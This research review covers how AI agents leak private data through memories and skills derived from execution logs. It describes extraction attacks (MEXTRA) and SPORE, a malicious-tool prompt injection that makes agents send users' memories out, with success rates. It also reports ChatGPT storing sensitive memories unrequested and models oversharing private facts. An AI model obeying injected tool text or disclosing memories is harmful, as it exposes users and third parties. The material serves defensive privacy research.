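# Leakage of Sensitive Data Through the Memories and Skills AI Agents Learn from Their Execution Logs

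## How agents turn execution logs into memories and skills

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files or email. While it works, the software around it keeps an execution log, which researchers call a trajectory. The log records the instructions, tool calls, tool results, answers and any reasoning the model exposes. Developers keep trajectories to find faults, and since about 2023 they have also used them to help agents learn. A model reads old trajectories and writes shorter texts from them, such as summaries, rules or reusable instructions, and the agent reads these texts before a later task. Some developers also train a model on the trajectories themselves. A derived artifact is anything lasting that either process produces, from a one-line note to trained weights.

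Logs of real work contain private facts, passwords and business secrets, and a model that condenses a log into a memory or skill may include them. An agent can then reveal them weeks later to someone who never had access to the log, or after the log's owner has deleted it.

### What a trajectory contains

An agent's trajectory contains the user's messages and the model's replies, as a chat log does, along with what the agent accessed during the run. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), most logging tools record the structure and operations of a run, and some also record its intermediate states, the reasoning the model exposed and the permissions behind each action.

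Most of the sensitive data enters the logs through the agent's tools. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's help page *claude directory*, Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If the agent opens a settings file with a password in it, the password goes into the transcript. The transcripts are unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them.

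In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), two engineers at Intel, searched 45 real sessions of a coding agent, about 102,000 log records, for strings that look like credentials. They found matches in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts typed by the human, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools. The 208 matches in which the researchers had high confidence came from five distinct tokens, so each token appeared about forty times on average. All the sessions belonged to one developer using one product, so the rate is a poor guide to anyone else's logs. The repetition matters more than the rate because it shows that the agent had copied the secrets many times within the log before anyone derived memories or skills from it.

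Trajectories also describe people who never used the agent or agreed to have their data recorded. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, point out that raw trajectories often capture private information from a web page or confidential data from a spreadsheet. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how agents work under reduced supervision, warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers or auditors who do not need them.

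### From the log to a later action

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes four steps for turning a trajectory into a skill: selection, abstraction or summarisation, organisation in memory, and packaging. Memories are made in much the same way. OpenAI's help page *Memories* describes the process for its coding agent, Codex. Codex logs each conversation as a thread. Once a thread has been idle for a while, a model extracts what looks useful, unless the thread is very short. Another model call consolidates the extracts into files on the user's computer, which hold summaries, durable entries and supporting evidence from earlier threads. Codex then injects these memories into later sessions.

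Codex's memory feature is off by default. Codex redacts secrets from the memories it generates, but OpenAI still tells users to review the files before sharing them. Users can also exclude every thread that used web search or certain outside tools. This removes a major source of other people's data, but Codex then learns nothing from those threads.

Distillation, which in this field means having a model condense many trajectories into a shorter artifact, determines most of what survives from the logs. (Elsewhere the word usually means training a small model on the outputs of a large one.) Yang and colleagues' system first shortens the trajectory by keeping only the opening step and the most recent ones, and by cutting each tool result to a fixed number of characters. A model then receives the shortened log, the existing skills and the outcome of the task, and in a single call proposes files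 to add, change or delete. The model's prompt includes an instruction to leave out task-specific values and identifiers. Because the truncation is designed to save space, a name in the first line of a tool result still reaches the model, and whether it ends up in a skill depends on whether the model follows that instruction.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, shows the same difference between what its rules contain and what it stores. An agent attempted a set of training tasks, retrying after failures, and the system collected all the trajectories in a pool. A model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes at different tasks, and maintained a list of rules by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting them. Each rule started with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raised the count, downvotes lowered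 it, and the system removed a rule when its count reached zero. The prompt included the instruction "Do not mention the trials in the rules", because the researchers wanted advice that would carry over to other tasks.

That instruction happens to favour privacy, but ExpeL also gave the agent raw logs. For each new task, the agent received the full list of rules and the unedited logs of successful trajectories from the most similar earlier tasks.

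How an agent will use what it retrieves is also uncertain. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) notes that in ExpeL and similar systems, the retrieved skill, rule or fact is an input to a language model that still decides each step. A stored secret may therefore go unused for many tasks and then appear in an answer or in the text of a tool call.

Agents can also make new memories from existing ones. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, a model reads an existing memory store alongside past session transcripts and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale entries. Each job can read up to 100 sessions. The job leaves the original store unchanged so that the user can reject the result. Any private fact carried over to the new store therefore exists in both.

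### One sentence in six products

In an invented example, a receptionist asks a clinic's scheduling agent to move a physiotherapy appointment for a patient, Ruth Adler. The agent reads about her treatment in her file, writes in its log, "Ruth Adler cannot take evening slots because of dialysis," and books Tuesday at 10:15. Adler has never used the agent and does not know that the log exists. The table shows how the sentence about her might appear in each of the main products that developers make from trajectories.

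| Product | How the sentence might stand there | What a reader still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record kept as an example | The whole log, including the sentence and the patient file | Her name, her illness and whatever else the file held |
| Session summary | "Moved Ruth Adler's physiotherapy to Tuesday morning; dialysis rules out evenings." | Her name and her illness |
| Extracted fact | "Ruth Adler: no evening appointments." | Her name and a restriction, whose reason a reader may guess |
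| General rule | "Ask about dialysis before offering an evening slot." | That the clinic has probably dealt with a dialysis patient |
| Skill folder | The same rule as an instruction, with a worked example: "Input: R. Adler, dialysis. Output: Tuesday, 10:15." | From the instruction, little; from the example, her name and illness |
| Fine-tuned weights | No readable sentence | Nothing by inspection; a suitable prompt might bring back the name and the illness together |

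The wording of each entry depends on the model that condensed the log, so the rows are not in order of safety. The extracted fact could just as easily have kept its reason. A rule written in general terms can still describe one person. In a small clinic, "dialysis patients with Tuesday physiotherapy need mornings" may fit only Adler. Some systems do not condense logs at all. Memento, which *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) compares with several others, stores raw trajectories, and the model must work out the lesson each time.

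Skills need a closer look because people share them. A skill is a folder containing at least one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires this file to begin with a name and a description, followed by instructions in free text. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. Agents read the name and description of every installed skill at startup, the instructions when a task calls for the skill, and the other files only as needed. A patient's name in the description would therefore enter every session. The standard also recommends including "Examples of inputs and outputs", and the easiest example to use is the case the agent has just finished. Skills often come from finished work, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to ask the agent to capture its successful approaches and common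 mistakes in a skill.

Weights are the hardest product to inspect, so developers concentrate on filtering the training data. *TrajLong* (2026), which trains a model on agents' work for real users, removed names, email addresses, card numbers and similar identifiers. It also discarded whole trajectories that involved internal documents or prominent company identifiers, and used a language model to screen the rest for sensitive tasks. That last step might have discarded Adler's log, which would still have mentioned her dialysis if only her name had been removed.

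Agents also make new memories and skills from existing ones. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat an agent's memory as a graph, with an edge from each artifact to whatever a system made with its help, and note that a deleted preference may survive in a summary. Ordinary settings can also delete a source but keep what the agent derived from it. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but its clean-up does not delete the "auto memory", which Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes as notes the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences.

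### What leaked, in what, to whom and how

Four questions make different leaks comparable: what was sensitive, which artifact carried it, who saw it, and through which channel it reached them.

For Adler, the sensitive information is the link between her name and her illness. Either one alone does much less harm. In a company's logs, the sensitive information may be a customer's identity or a password, which is dangerous even without a name attached.

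An agent's use of memory can expose different information to different observers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such systems, discusses a scheduling assistant that remembers its user's medical restriction. The company hosting the memory can see that the assistant looked something up, the booking service can see the time it chose, and a later session may recover the restriction from a summary. A safeguard against one of these observers may not protect against the others.

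The fact can leak through four channels. The agent may put it in an answer, as when another patient persuades the agent to print the past bookings it has retrieved (an extraction attack). The agent may put it in a tool call, for instance an email asking the physiotherapist for "a morning, she is on dialysis". The clinic may share the artifact file itself, for instance by giving its skill folder to a partner clinic. Or the agent may reveal the fact through an observable choice without writing it anywhere. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents that overshare on the web, assumes an observer who monitors an agent's clicks and scrolling as well as the text it types.

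Lin and colleagues illustrate the last channel with a booking. Suppose two histories are identical except that one contains the restriction on evenings. If an agent always requests the evening slot without the restriction and never with it, a single request reveals to the booking service which history is the true one. Choosing only between daytime slots in both cases closes the channel, but then people with no restriction cannot get evening slots either. The researchers did not test this argument experimentally, but it shows that a text filter cannot close the channel, since the request contains nothing to filter. The service learns only that the person cannot do evenings, and would have to know or guess something more to infer dialysis.

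### Copying, paraphrase and inference

Sensitive content can survive in an artifact in three ways, and each calls for a different check. The original string may reappear verbatim, perhaps in an encoded form. The artifact may contain a paraphrase, such as "has her blood cleaned three nights a week", which a search for "dialysis" would miss. Or a reader may be able to infer a fact the artifact never states by combining its contents with something they already know.

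In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured copying and inference on the same logs. They ran 240 simulated data-processing jobs for invented customers, prepared each log for sharing under 15 policies, and tried to identify the right customer from 32 candidates. One policy replaced emails, keys and other recognisable patterns with placeholders. Under that policy, a simple search identified the customer in 49 runs. A search that also normalised the text, undoing disguises such as "at" and "dot" in an address, identified the customer in 225. The same search on the unredacted logs identified the customer in only 65 runs, because those logs also exposed other customers and the candidates tied.

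A stricter policy withheld the records and reported only comparisons, such as whether any of the rows belonged to the customer who had asked. Neither search identified anyone from these exports. But the exports still contained row counts, and under each of the 15 policies, an attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs. Removing selected counters from the comparison export stopped the attack, and the researchers' original diagnostic program could still repair the faulty jobs.

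The customers were synthetic and the attacker started with a convenient list, so 97 in 240 is not an estimate of the risk in a real company. Still, the attacker did identify people from a number that people don't usually think of as personal. In the clinic, a skill that omits Adler's name and illness might still mention a patient who comes in thirteen times a month, and a reader who knows that dialysis usually takes place three times a week could guess the patient's illness.

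## Extracting other users' records from an agent's stored experience

An agent that learns from past work reads old records when it handles new requests. If all users share one memory store, some of those records belong to other users, and anyone who can send the agent a request can try to make it reveal them. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, made the first systematic attempt to do this from the outside. In their attack, MEXTRA, the attacker could only send requests and could not see the model, its instructions or the store.

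### Thirty requests to two agents

The researchers tested two existing agents. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code. RAP (Retrieval-Augmented Planning) shops on a simulated website. Both store users' requests paired with the solutions the agent produced. When a new request arrives, EHRAgent retrieves the four pairs with the most similar requests, and RAP retrieves three. The model receives those pairs as examples to imitate.

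In the main test, each agent's memory held 200 requests. EHRAgent's requests came from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and RAP's came from the shopping simulation, so the experiment exposed no users of a live service. The attacker wanted the old requests rather than the solutions, because anyone with a request can easily have the agent solve it again. A clinician's question about treatment can by itself reveal a patient's condition.

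Asking the agent to repeat everything it has been given works poorly because the model's input also contains instructions, tool descriptions and database details. The attacker has to single out the retrieved user requests and give them priority over the task. The attacker also has to ask for them in a form the agent can produce. A shopping agent, for example, may be unable to print a list but can type text into a search field. The agent can reveal only the records it has retrieved, and the wording of the attacker's request determines which ones it retrieves, so the attacker needs many requests that differ enough to bring up different records.

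The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 such requests for each agent. They recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. When they left out the part specifying the output format, they recovered 36 and 6. The omission affected EHRAgent less because its code can print text anyway.

Over the 30 requests, EHRAgent retrieved only 55 different records and RAP only 27, and both agents revealed nearly all of them. The attack was limited because similarly worded requests kept retrieving the same records. At four records per request, EHRAgent could have retrieved up to 120 different ones.

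The number of records leaked therefore depends on the similarity measure. EHRAgent ranks old requests by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. RAP compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Switching EHRAgent to embeddings reduced the number of recovered records from 50 to 20, while switching RAP to edit distance increased it from 26 to 46. Retrieving more records per request also increased the leak, although RAP often failed to return the whole set when it retrieved four or more.

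Larger memories leaked more records. As the memory grew from 50 to 500 records, the number recovered rose from 31 to 59 for EHRAgent and from 18 to 34 for RAP. The researchers conclude that larger memories carry more risk. This is true of the total number leaked, but the share recovered from EHRAgent fell from 62% to about 12%, so the same thirty requests were less likely to expose any particular record. An attacker can send more than thirty requests, and the researchers saw no clear slowdown in recovery up to 50 requests.

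They also tested an attacker who had worked out which similarity measure the agent used. This attacker can vary the length of the requests if the measure is edit distance, or add words from different topics if it uses embeddings. With 50 requests to RAP, adding these words raised the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84. The agent did not reveal all the retrieved records, partly because the added words sometimes weakened the rest of the request.

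RAP leaked less with a weaker model, but it also completed far fewer tasks. With Llama3-70b it revealed 17 records and completed only 8% of its shopping tasks, compared with 26 records and around 40% of tasks with GPT-4o.

*MRMMIA* (2026) presents an attack that infers whether a particular record is in a chat agent's memory. Knowing only that the record exists may be damaging if it concerns an illness. In *Topology Matters* (2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues studied groups of connected agents, which the MEXTRA experiments had left out. They recommend connecting agents sparsely and keeping the agent that holds the data as far as possible from a potential attacker.

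Shared memory can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how information that is correct for one user can silently spoil another user's results. In a hypothetical example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent helps one scientist with crystallography experiments and writes the methods into a playbook that the whole research group shares. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished research direction.

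### Separate memories and a malicious tool

Wang and colleagues pointed out that their agents did not separate users or sessions, and that separating them would limit the attack. In a system that separates users, each record carries its user's identifier, and the agent searches only the current user's records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users by Mudgal and colleagues in which one user received another's entries because the agent searched a shared pool. Separate stores, a filter on ownership, or an ownership check on the retrieved text could each prevent this kind of leak.

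The software has to apply the rule separating users' records on every route into the store, and developers sometimes miss one. The memory library AgentMemory failed the test for isolation between users in the benchmark from *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). According to a later bug report, the library's shared search function left out the filter that keeps each agent's records apart.

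Even correct isolation of each user's memory protects only against other users. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, accept that isolation stops one user from querying another's memory, and say that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 use it. Their attacker instead publishes a tool, such as a weather service, waits for people's agents to use it, and can change what it returns at any time after installation.

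The attack relies on agents that search long-term memory automatically whenever they receive new input, including a tool's reply. The text of a weather report, for example, can influence which of the user's memories the agent retrieves, and the agent may then pass those memories to the tool in its next call. The attack does not expose other users' memories, because the agent reads only the current user's memory.

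Gao and colleagues call their attack SPORE. The tool's first reply instructs the agent to keep sending back what it retrieves, and this instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory. Later replies contain only topics for the memory search, which the attacker chooses to reach records the tool hasn't yet received. Earlier attacks combined the instruction and the topic in one text, and the unchanging instruction pulled every search towards the same records.

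Agent platforms commonly allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per user request, so before the agent reaches the limit, the tool sends text that can restart the process later. This text may stay in the current conversation, or the agent may save it to long-term memory, where an ordinary question in a new conversation can retrieve it.

For the main tests, the researchers gave 200 records from a public collection of medical consultations to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. In the "unlimited" setting, which allowed 200 triggers (user requests that call the tool), SPORE obtained 80.0% of the records. MEXTRA, adapted to work through a tool, obtained 3.0%, and the best earlier method obtained 30.0%.

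In a more restrictive test, each trigger opened a new conversation, and the user then asked about other things. SPORE obtained 47.0% of the records with 20 triggers and 14.0% with one. When the agent saved the restarting text to long-term memory, SPORE obtained 76.5% with one trigger, but only because the simulated user then asked 200 everyday questions close to the topic under which the tool had hidden the text. With questions less similar to that topic, it obtained 42.0%.

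A victim might notice the attack, because the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests in the test with 200 triggers. The researchers also ran SPORE on Dify and Coze, two production platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. It obtained between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the pattern of triggers. These tests also used the researchers' own test data, so they show that the attack works on commercial software but not that anyone has used it against real people. *ContextLeak* (2026), a separate study of malicious tools, found that such tools could also obtain users' prompts and conversation histories.

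Two defences reduced the leakage but did not stop it. In the 200-trigger test, SPORE still obtained 54.0% of the records when a second model filtered instructions out of the tool's replies, and 32.5% when the agent had a standing instruction not to send out private data. Gao and colleagues argue that defences written in ordinary language will remain vulnerable to attackers who optimise their wording. They want platforms to classify memories by sensitivity and limit which ones each tool can receive. In the clinic, a weather service would then get no patient data, and a booking service would get appointment times but no diagnoses. They did not build or test such a system.

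### Leakage depends on what an attacker can see

A tool can thus have access to a memory that other users cannot reach. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that privacy risk depends on whether the agent's use of private data affects something an attacker can observe, such as an answer, a tool call or a tool's result, and not only on where the data is stored.

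Their measurement framework, CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage), distinguishes the items an agent retrieves from those an attacker can recover from its visible output, because an agent may use a private record without revealing it, or reveal only part of it. The researchers applied the framework to versions of EHRAgent and RAP, a small document store, and a tool-based workflow. They sent 30 attack requests to each, used five models, and repeated every test five times. The table gives the range across the models.

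| Where the data was and how it came out | Requests that revealed at least one retrieved item | Requests that revealed every retrieved item |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory (both agents) | 100% | 100% |
| Document store, through the answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool workflow, through what the agent sent to the tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool workflow, through the tool's result repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

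The 100% for memory means that each request revealed all the records the agent had retrieved for it, not that the attacker extracted every record in the store. The rows are also only roughly comparable, because the memories held 200 records and the agent retrieved three or four at a time, while the other stores held five items and the agent retrieved two. Some of the difference may come from this set-up rather than the channel.

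The two tool channels provide a better comparison because the surrounding task was the same. With GPT-4o, 49% of requests revealed every retrieved item through what the agent sent to the tool, and 100% did so through the repeated result. DeepSeek leaked almost everything through both channels. These results support testing each channel with the model that will run the agent, but they don't establish a general ranking of channels.

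Leakage depended heavily on the attacker's wording. When the researchers removed the parts that asked for private data but kept the task, at most 6.7% of requests to the tool workflow leaked anything. They also read 200 outputs from the main experiments by hand. An automatic search for exact matches had found nothing in 112 of them, but 12 of those 112 paraphrased private information.

A developer who checks only an agent's final answers may miss leaks elsewhere. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents, and in the first version of its results, checking only the final answers missed 41.7% of the privacy violations.

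### Deciding who may read a memory

If an agent may reveal whatever it reads, developers can try to limit what it reads. Fully isolating each user's records does this, but it also prevents users from sharing useful lessons. Developers can instead mask private details before storing the text, or add random noise to retrieval to get a formal privacy guarantee. Another option, access scoping, leaves the text unchanged and attaches a rule about who may see it.

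*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a system that makes each memory available to one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. The system checks privacy only when it opens a memory to other users. It can share a user's preferred document format among that user's agents without a check, but a lesson about a faulty software library must pass one before the system shares it with other users.

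The check depends on a person or model correctly deciding what is private. In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had a language model decide. Their system extracts facts from a user's message, and the model labels each one private or public before the system stores it. The model's instructions treat health, finances, personal preferences and individual schedules as private, and team deadlines and announcements as public. An ordinary database filter then enforces the labels, so a search can return only public memories and the current user's own private ones, however the request is worded.

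On 672 synthetic interactions involving 93 users, the best of the five models tested, GPT-5.4, chose the right label 96.0% of the time, and the worst 89.5%. These scores don't distinguish between marking a public fact private, which makes the system less useful, and marking a private fact public, which opens it to every user because AIM has no intermediate group such as a team. The database filter enforces wrong labels as reliably as right ones. An attacker could look for mislabelled memories by asking ordinary questions, and any user can put false information into the public store.

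AIM also assumes that a private fact belongs to the user who supplied it. When the clinic's receptionist tells the agent about Ruth Adler's dialysis, the private memory belongs to the receptionist. Other staff can't retrieve it, but Adler has no control over it because she isn't a user.

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) labels each memory with its audience, the set of people and agents who were present when the system recorded it, rather than asking a model what is private. The system takes their identities from the email, chat or messaging service. The agent may read a memory only when everyone in the current conversation is in that memory's audience (V ⊆ A, where V is the set of current participants and A is the audience). If the system can't tell who is present, the agent may read only public memories. An earlier paper, *Authorization Before Context* (2026), introduced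 this rule for recorded facts, and Liu extends it to whatever the agent derives from them.

Suppose a clinic manager's agent learns one fact in a conversation with the receptionist and the physiotherapist, and another in a conversation with the receptionist alone. If the agent summarizes the facts separately, each summary keeps its fact's original audience. If it combines them into one summary, only the people in both audiences, the manager and the receptionist, can see it. The physiotherapist can't, because the summary could reveal the second fact. If the system lacks a complete record of a summary's sources, it suppresses the summary. The manager can explicitly permit more people to see a particular memory, but that permission doesn't extend to anything the agent later derives from the memory.

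Intersection can severely restrict access when many people contribute. If an agent distilled a rule from separate conversations with fifty users, only the agent's owner would have access to it, so none of the fifty could benefit unless the owner explicitly shared it. Blanket suppression is even more restrictive. In eight small test cases, the derived memory remained available to the entitled audience every time under intersection and never under blanket suppression.

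Liu tested the design on 10,000 synthetic histories involving several people. Two versions of it assembled 200,000 inputs for the model, and none contained a forbidden memory. An agent that searched without regard to audience put forbidden memories into 82% of its inputs. The rule guarantees zero leaks if the software follows it, and the 82% comes from histories that Liu had filled with similar facts about other people, so neither number is an estimate of how often real agents leak.

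With eight competing facts about other people, the top five results under the audience rule included 97% of the relevant evidence that the participants were entitled to see. The unrestricted search included only 67%, because other people's records crowded out the right ones. A developer would therefore have no reason to give up privacy for better retrieval, at least when the memory is full of similar facts about different people.

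The guarantee depends on the system correctly identifying everyone present, recording every source of a derived memory, and applying the rule on every path from the store to the model. Liu tested the first condition by introducing faults such as missing, conflicting or forged identities. A policy that let the agent continue despite these faults exposed forbidden memories in 11 of the 13 cases where it could have. Three cautious policies exposed none, but each withheld between 11 and 27 of the 43 memories that people were entitled to see.

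*Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a bug that shows how the second assumption can fail. A memory system extracted facts from users' records without passing on the owner's identity. In the developers' example, a user called Alice records a meeting with Mallory, and the system stores the extracted fact with an empty owner field. Everyone can then read that fact, although the original record remains protected. The developers found the error before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner's label to the new fact.

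The audience rule does not prevent attacks like SPORE. When the owner is alone with the agent, the rule lets the agent read every current memory, and a malicious tool can then try to obtain those memories through the agent's calls. Liu's guarantee does not cover prompt injection, in which outside text takes control of an agent, or the actions an agent takes after reading a memory. For future work, Liu proposes a separate gateway that would authorise each external action together with the exact data the agent would send.

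## What assistants write down about their users, and masking it before storage

Access rules determine who can read a memory, but the harm from a leak also depends on what the assistant saved. Outsiders rarely see what assistants save because the companies that run them do not publish their users' memories. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) obtained a sample of memories from the users themselves.

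### 2,050 memories from ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under this rule and donated it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. All 80 had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it.

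ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and the exported histories include these calls. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people, and traced each one to the user message just before it. In conversations that produced memories, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message in which a keyword search found a request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. The search may have missed some requests, since the trigger words listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed four requests for every one it found, about 80% of the entries would still have been unrequested. OpenAI's help page said at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask".

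According to the same page, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every entry. In a workshop version of the paper, Dash and colleagues report that 575 entries (28%) contained personal data and 151 (7%) contained data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Health was the most common of these. The researchers detected user requests for only 84 entries of any kind, so at least 67 of the 151 sensitive entries had no detected request.

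The share of people affected was much larger than the share of entries. Of the 65 people with memories, 59 had at least one entry with personal data and 35 had at least one with data from a special category. GPT-4o's labels are rough, however. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

About half of the entries (52%) described a mental state, usually a wish or a preference. Some were much more intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". A filter that looks for names and account numbers would remove nothing from that note.

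Most entries reflected what the user had said. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the current conversation or in earlier memories, and 47% appeared in the message that triggered it. An entry can reuse someone's words and still get the meaning wrong, although Dash and colleagues present the 84% as the share of memories grounded in what users said. GPT-4o's ratings are a better guide to whether the entries were grounded. It rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from the history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored that they like Nirvana. Some of the low ratings may be due to uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

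The researchers also tried to remove personal details before they reached the memory. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts what ChatGPT would store from a message and suggests wording that doesn't connect the request to the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. The researchers tested two versions on about 36 messages that had produced memories. GPT-4o judged the new wording less revealing in 94% of cases for one version and all cases for the other. Two of the researchers judged that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

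This test compared the wordings but did not check whether ChatGPT stored less after receiving the new ones. Rewording also works only for what a user types. It would not have helped Ruth Adler, the clinic's patient, because the agent learned about her dialysis from her file.

### The right fact in the wrong message

Removing every sensitive fact from memory would make an assistant much less useful, because the same fact can be necessary in one message and harmful in another. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains the difference by defining a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting. The clinic's agent may tell the physiotherapist about Adler's dialysis, because the physiotherapist treats her. The agent violates her privacy if it uses the same memory to mention the dialysis in a letter to her employer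 confirming that she attended an appointment.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make this distinction. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 recorded facts each, about matters such as money, health, housing and legal disputes. A model received all of a person's facts as memories and had to write a message for a particular purpose, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. Each person had about 46 such tasks.

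GPT-5 labelled each fact as one the message needed or one it should leave out. It did this in the role of three kinds of people, from someone who distrusts organisations that ask for data to someone who worries little about privacy, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed. On average, a task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. Another model then checked which facts appeared in each message, counting a fact only if the message stated it in full.

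The researchers scored a model by the share of a person's facts that it revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 wrote every message five times, the share reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts in different attempts. The score can't fall with further use, since one leak is enough to count a fact as revealed. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in one attempt, the probability of at least one leak in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 5% per attempt, five attempts give about 23%. The 25.1% is therefore a share of facts, not of messages, and it reflects the risk to someone who relies on an assistant for years.

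Models that leaked less also often left out necessary facts. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% and had a violation score of 69.1%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, and the kind of mistake they made is more informative. They usually recognised which area of a person's life was relevant but shared too much from it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included most of the financial details the office needed, along with others it didn't need. Some leaks came from unrelated areas. One message gave an employer's benefits coordinator the case number of a divorce, and another told emergency room staff about a withheld bonus.

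With more cautious prompts, GPT-5 revealed fewer facts that it should have withheld, but also fewer that it should have shared. Reasoning before answering worked better in a test with Qwen-3 30B, reducing violations with almost no loss of necessary facts. Further training can make leakage worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used *CIMemories* as one of its tests, describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may disclose private memories unprompted where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

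*Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, investigates another approach, which divides the same memories into areas of life before the model reads them. This might keep the divorce out of a message about employee benefits, but it would not by itself stop a model from sharing too much from the relevant area.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the *CIMemories* data because many memories make sense only alongside others and a large part of the labels is missing from the release. Some of those gaps may be deliberate, since the *CIMemories* researchers left a fact unlabelled when the three imagined people disagreed, but they still make the results harder to reproduce.

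### Secrets that no single record contains

In *CIMemories*, each sensitive fact is already in memory as a sentence that a careful reader could recognise as sensitive. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) studies secrets that emerge only when an agent combines several records. In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the programme code used to book it. Later, a public directory entry explains that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each record is harmless alone, but together they show that the user will attend counselling there on that date. The agent may then mention the counselling when the user asks only for a packing list.

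A check made when a record is stored cannot catch a secret that only several records together reveal, because the record that makes the others sensitive may not exist yet. The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 synthetic cases of this kind. Each case spreads the clues over four or five sessions and ends with an ordinary task that does not require the secret. Three models checked every case. All three had to find that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the complete history.

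Yang and colleagues ran the sessions through six memory systems. For the final task, each system retrieved up to five records for the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts. The model attempted each task three times, and a case counted as disclosed if at least two answers connected the right person with the service, the place and the date. The model disclosed between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It disclosed 22.9% when given the complete history and none when given no history.

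A low disclosure rate doesn't always mean that a system protects its users. LangMem had the lowest rate, but the service, place and date all reached the model in only about 60% of its trials, so it had often lost information that a legitimate task might need. Memory can also make a secret easier to disclose. With A-Mem, which stores memories as linked notes, the model disclosed the secret in 15 cases where it had not done so when it read the complete history.

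The connections between records also mattered. One experiment replaced names and identifiers shared by several records with a different label at each occurrence, and compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. A search of the stored records for sensitive words would have found the same ones before and after the change, but disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT.

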